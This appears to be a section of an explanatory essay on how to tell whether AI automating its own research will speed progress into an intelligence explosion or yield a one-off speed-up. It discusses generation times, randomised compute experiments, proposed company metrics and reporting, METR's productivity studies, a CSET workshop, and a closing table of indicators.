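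Release dates are a poor guide to generation times, because a company can hold a finished model back or release several versions of one pretrained model within weeks. METR uses a better date, when most of Anthropic's staff could use a model, because the model can start helping with research then. A full report would also give the length of training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that current training runs can take three months or more, and that developers can avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. It is unclear how far such improvements can go, so companies would need to report the time these updates take separately from the time a new pretraining run takes.

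### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

With no new chips, software progress should speed up if automated AI research keeps accelerating, and slow down if it only passes through successive methods faster. AI companies keep buying chips, so nobody can observe this directly.

Analysts could try to subtract the effect of the extra chips, but they would need to estimate r to do so. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says this requires knowing how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Companies have not published enough detail for outsiders to do this well.

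An experiment would give a cleaner answer. Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho, who have both worked on estimates of r, propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much they improve the software. Companies normally give the most chips to the people and projects they think most promising, so without random assignment, some of the improvement attributed to the chips would have happened anyway.

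A company could use the same design to vary the number of AI researchers, which is easy because it can copy them. Suppose that with the same chips, 10 AI researchers improve efficiency by 10% in a month, 100 by 20%, and 1,000 by 40%. Extra labour is then still helping. If the results are instead 10%, 14% and 15%, the shortage of chips already limits progress. The first result would remove one objection to a software intelligence explosion, but it would not show that r is above 1.

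Whitfill and Ho also want tests of how much software progress comes from better data, and of whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. Patel and Han have started on the first question by separating the effect of data from that of algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues on the second by comparing designs at several sizes, but both studies used small models. As Whitfill and Ho acknowledge, testing an idea at the largest scale takes enough chips for a leading company's training run, so few organisations could do it. The randomised budgets still appear to be only a proposal.

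### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Most concern how much research AI does and whether people can still oversee it, and only a few directly concern the pace of progress. The most useful of these is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, both for training a model and for running it. The paper rates this metric as moderately to highly feasible, since analysts can calculate some of it from existing data.

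Several of the other metrics would help to date the end of the handover:

- **Capital share**, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power, should rise as AI replaces staff. It would approach 100% under either outcome.
- **Use of computing power** should shift towards running AI researchers inside the company.
- **Researchers' time**, which software could record automatically, would show whether people are leaving research or moving to new kinds of work.

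Chan and colleagues say that the metrics work best in combination. A rising capital share, for example, could mean only that experiments have become more expensive. Automation would be a more likely explanation if people were also spending less time on research and AI were using more of the chips. Chan and colleagues add that companies could report the sensitive metrics to governments in confidence.

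AI companies have begun some of this reporting. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It published a snapshot of each, and OpenAI has published similar figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed thresholds at which its figures would trigger limits. A single snapshot also can't show whether growth is still rising, so companies would have to repeat these measurements for years with the same definitions.

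Surveys of staff are cheaper but less reliable. In METR's experiment of early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its later survey, perhaps because they knew about that result.

In experiments of this kind, researchers randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on each task. That should remove the bias, but developers have become reluctant to take part fully. In a later experiment by METR (2026), one developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Companies could instead give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before other teams. Repeating this with every model would show whether each one adds more to research than the last.

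### How people read the same evidence

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

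- AI does more and more of the research, each advance helps it past the next bottleneck, and progress explodes.
- AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going, and progress fizzles out.
- AI automates some kinds of work and the rest hold back the overall pace.
- AI keeps taking over tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

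People who hold these different pictures interpret the same fact differently. AI models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks suggests that progress is speeding up if the remaining tasks resemble the automated ones, but that it will soon stall if AI has so far taken only the tasks that are easy to describe and check.

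The workshop's participants concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement and that an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but they still thought better data would be very valuable. They rated several measures as both useful and easy to collect, including the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in training methods, and researchers' own impressions. Ord's warning about time horizons applies to the task-length measure, and METR's experiment is relevant to researchers' impressions.

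They also suggested tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting the direction of research. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages. TasteVal and TASTE have since covered parts of generating and judging ideas, but not choosing a research programme.

Access to private data doesn't remove the problem. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

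The workshop's pessimism is most convincing for data from the handover. After that, the explosion and the fizzle lead to opposite growth rates, and the difference becomes harder to dismiss with each further method. If people keep finding new work to do, records of how they spend their time should show it. It would help if both sides wrote down now which results would change their minds.

| Measurement | If acceleration is sustained | If the speed-up is one-off | Available in late 2026 |
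|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after AI's share of the work stops rising | Keeps rising through several methods | Levels off or falls | Not yet: the handover is still under way |
| Gain and research cost of each sub-paradigm | Gain keeps exceeding the rise in cost | Cost rises at least as fast as the gain | Loss curves and capability scores, but not costs |
| Wait for the next method | Keeps shrinking, or stays negligible | May stay fixed or lengthen | One rough baseline |
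| Generation times | Keep falling, or reach a minimum while gains per generation grow | Reach a minimum while gains stay level or shrink | Mostly release dates |
| Software progress on fixed chips | Speeds up | Slows down | Small experiments only |
| Adding AI researchers on fixed chips | Keeps helping | May soon stop helping | Proposed |
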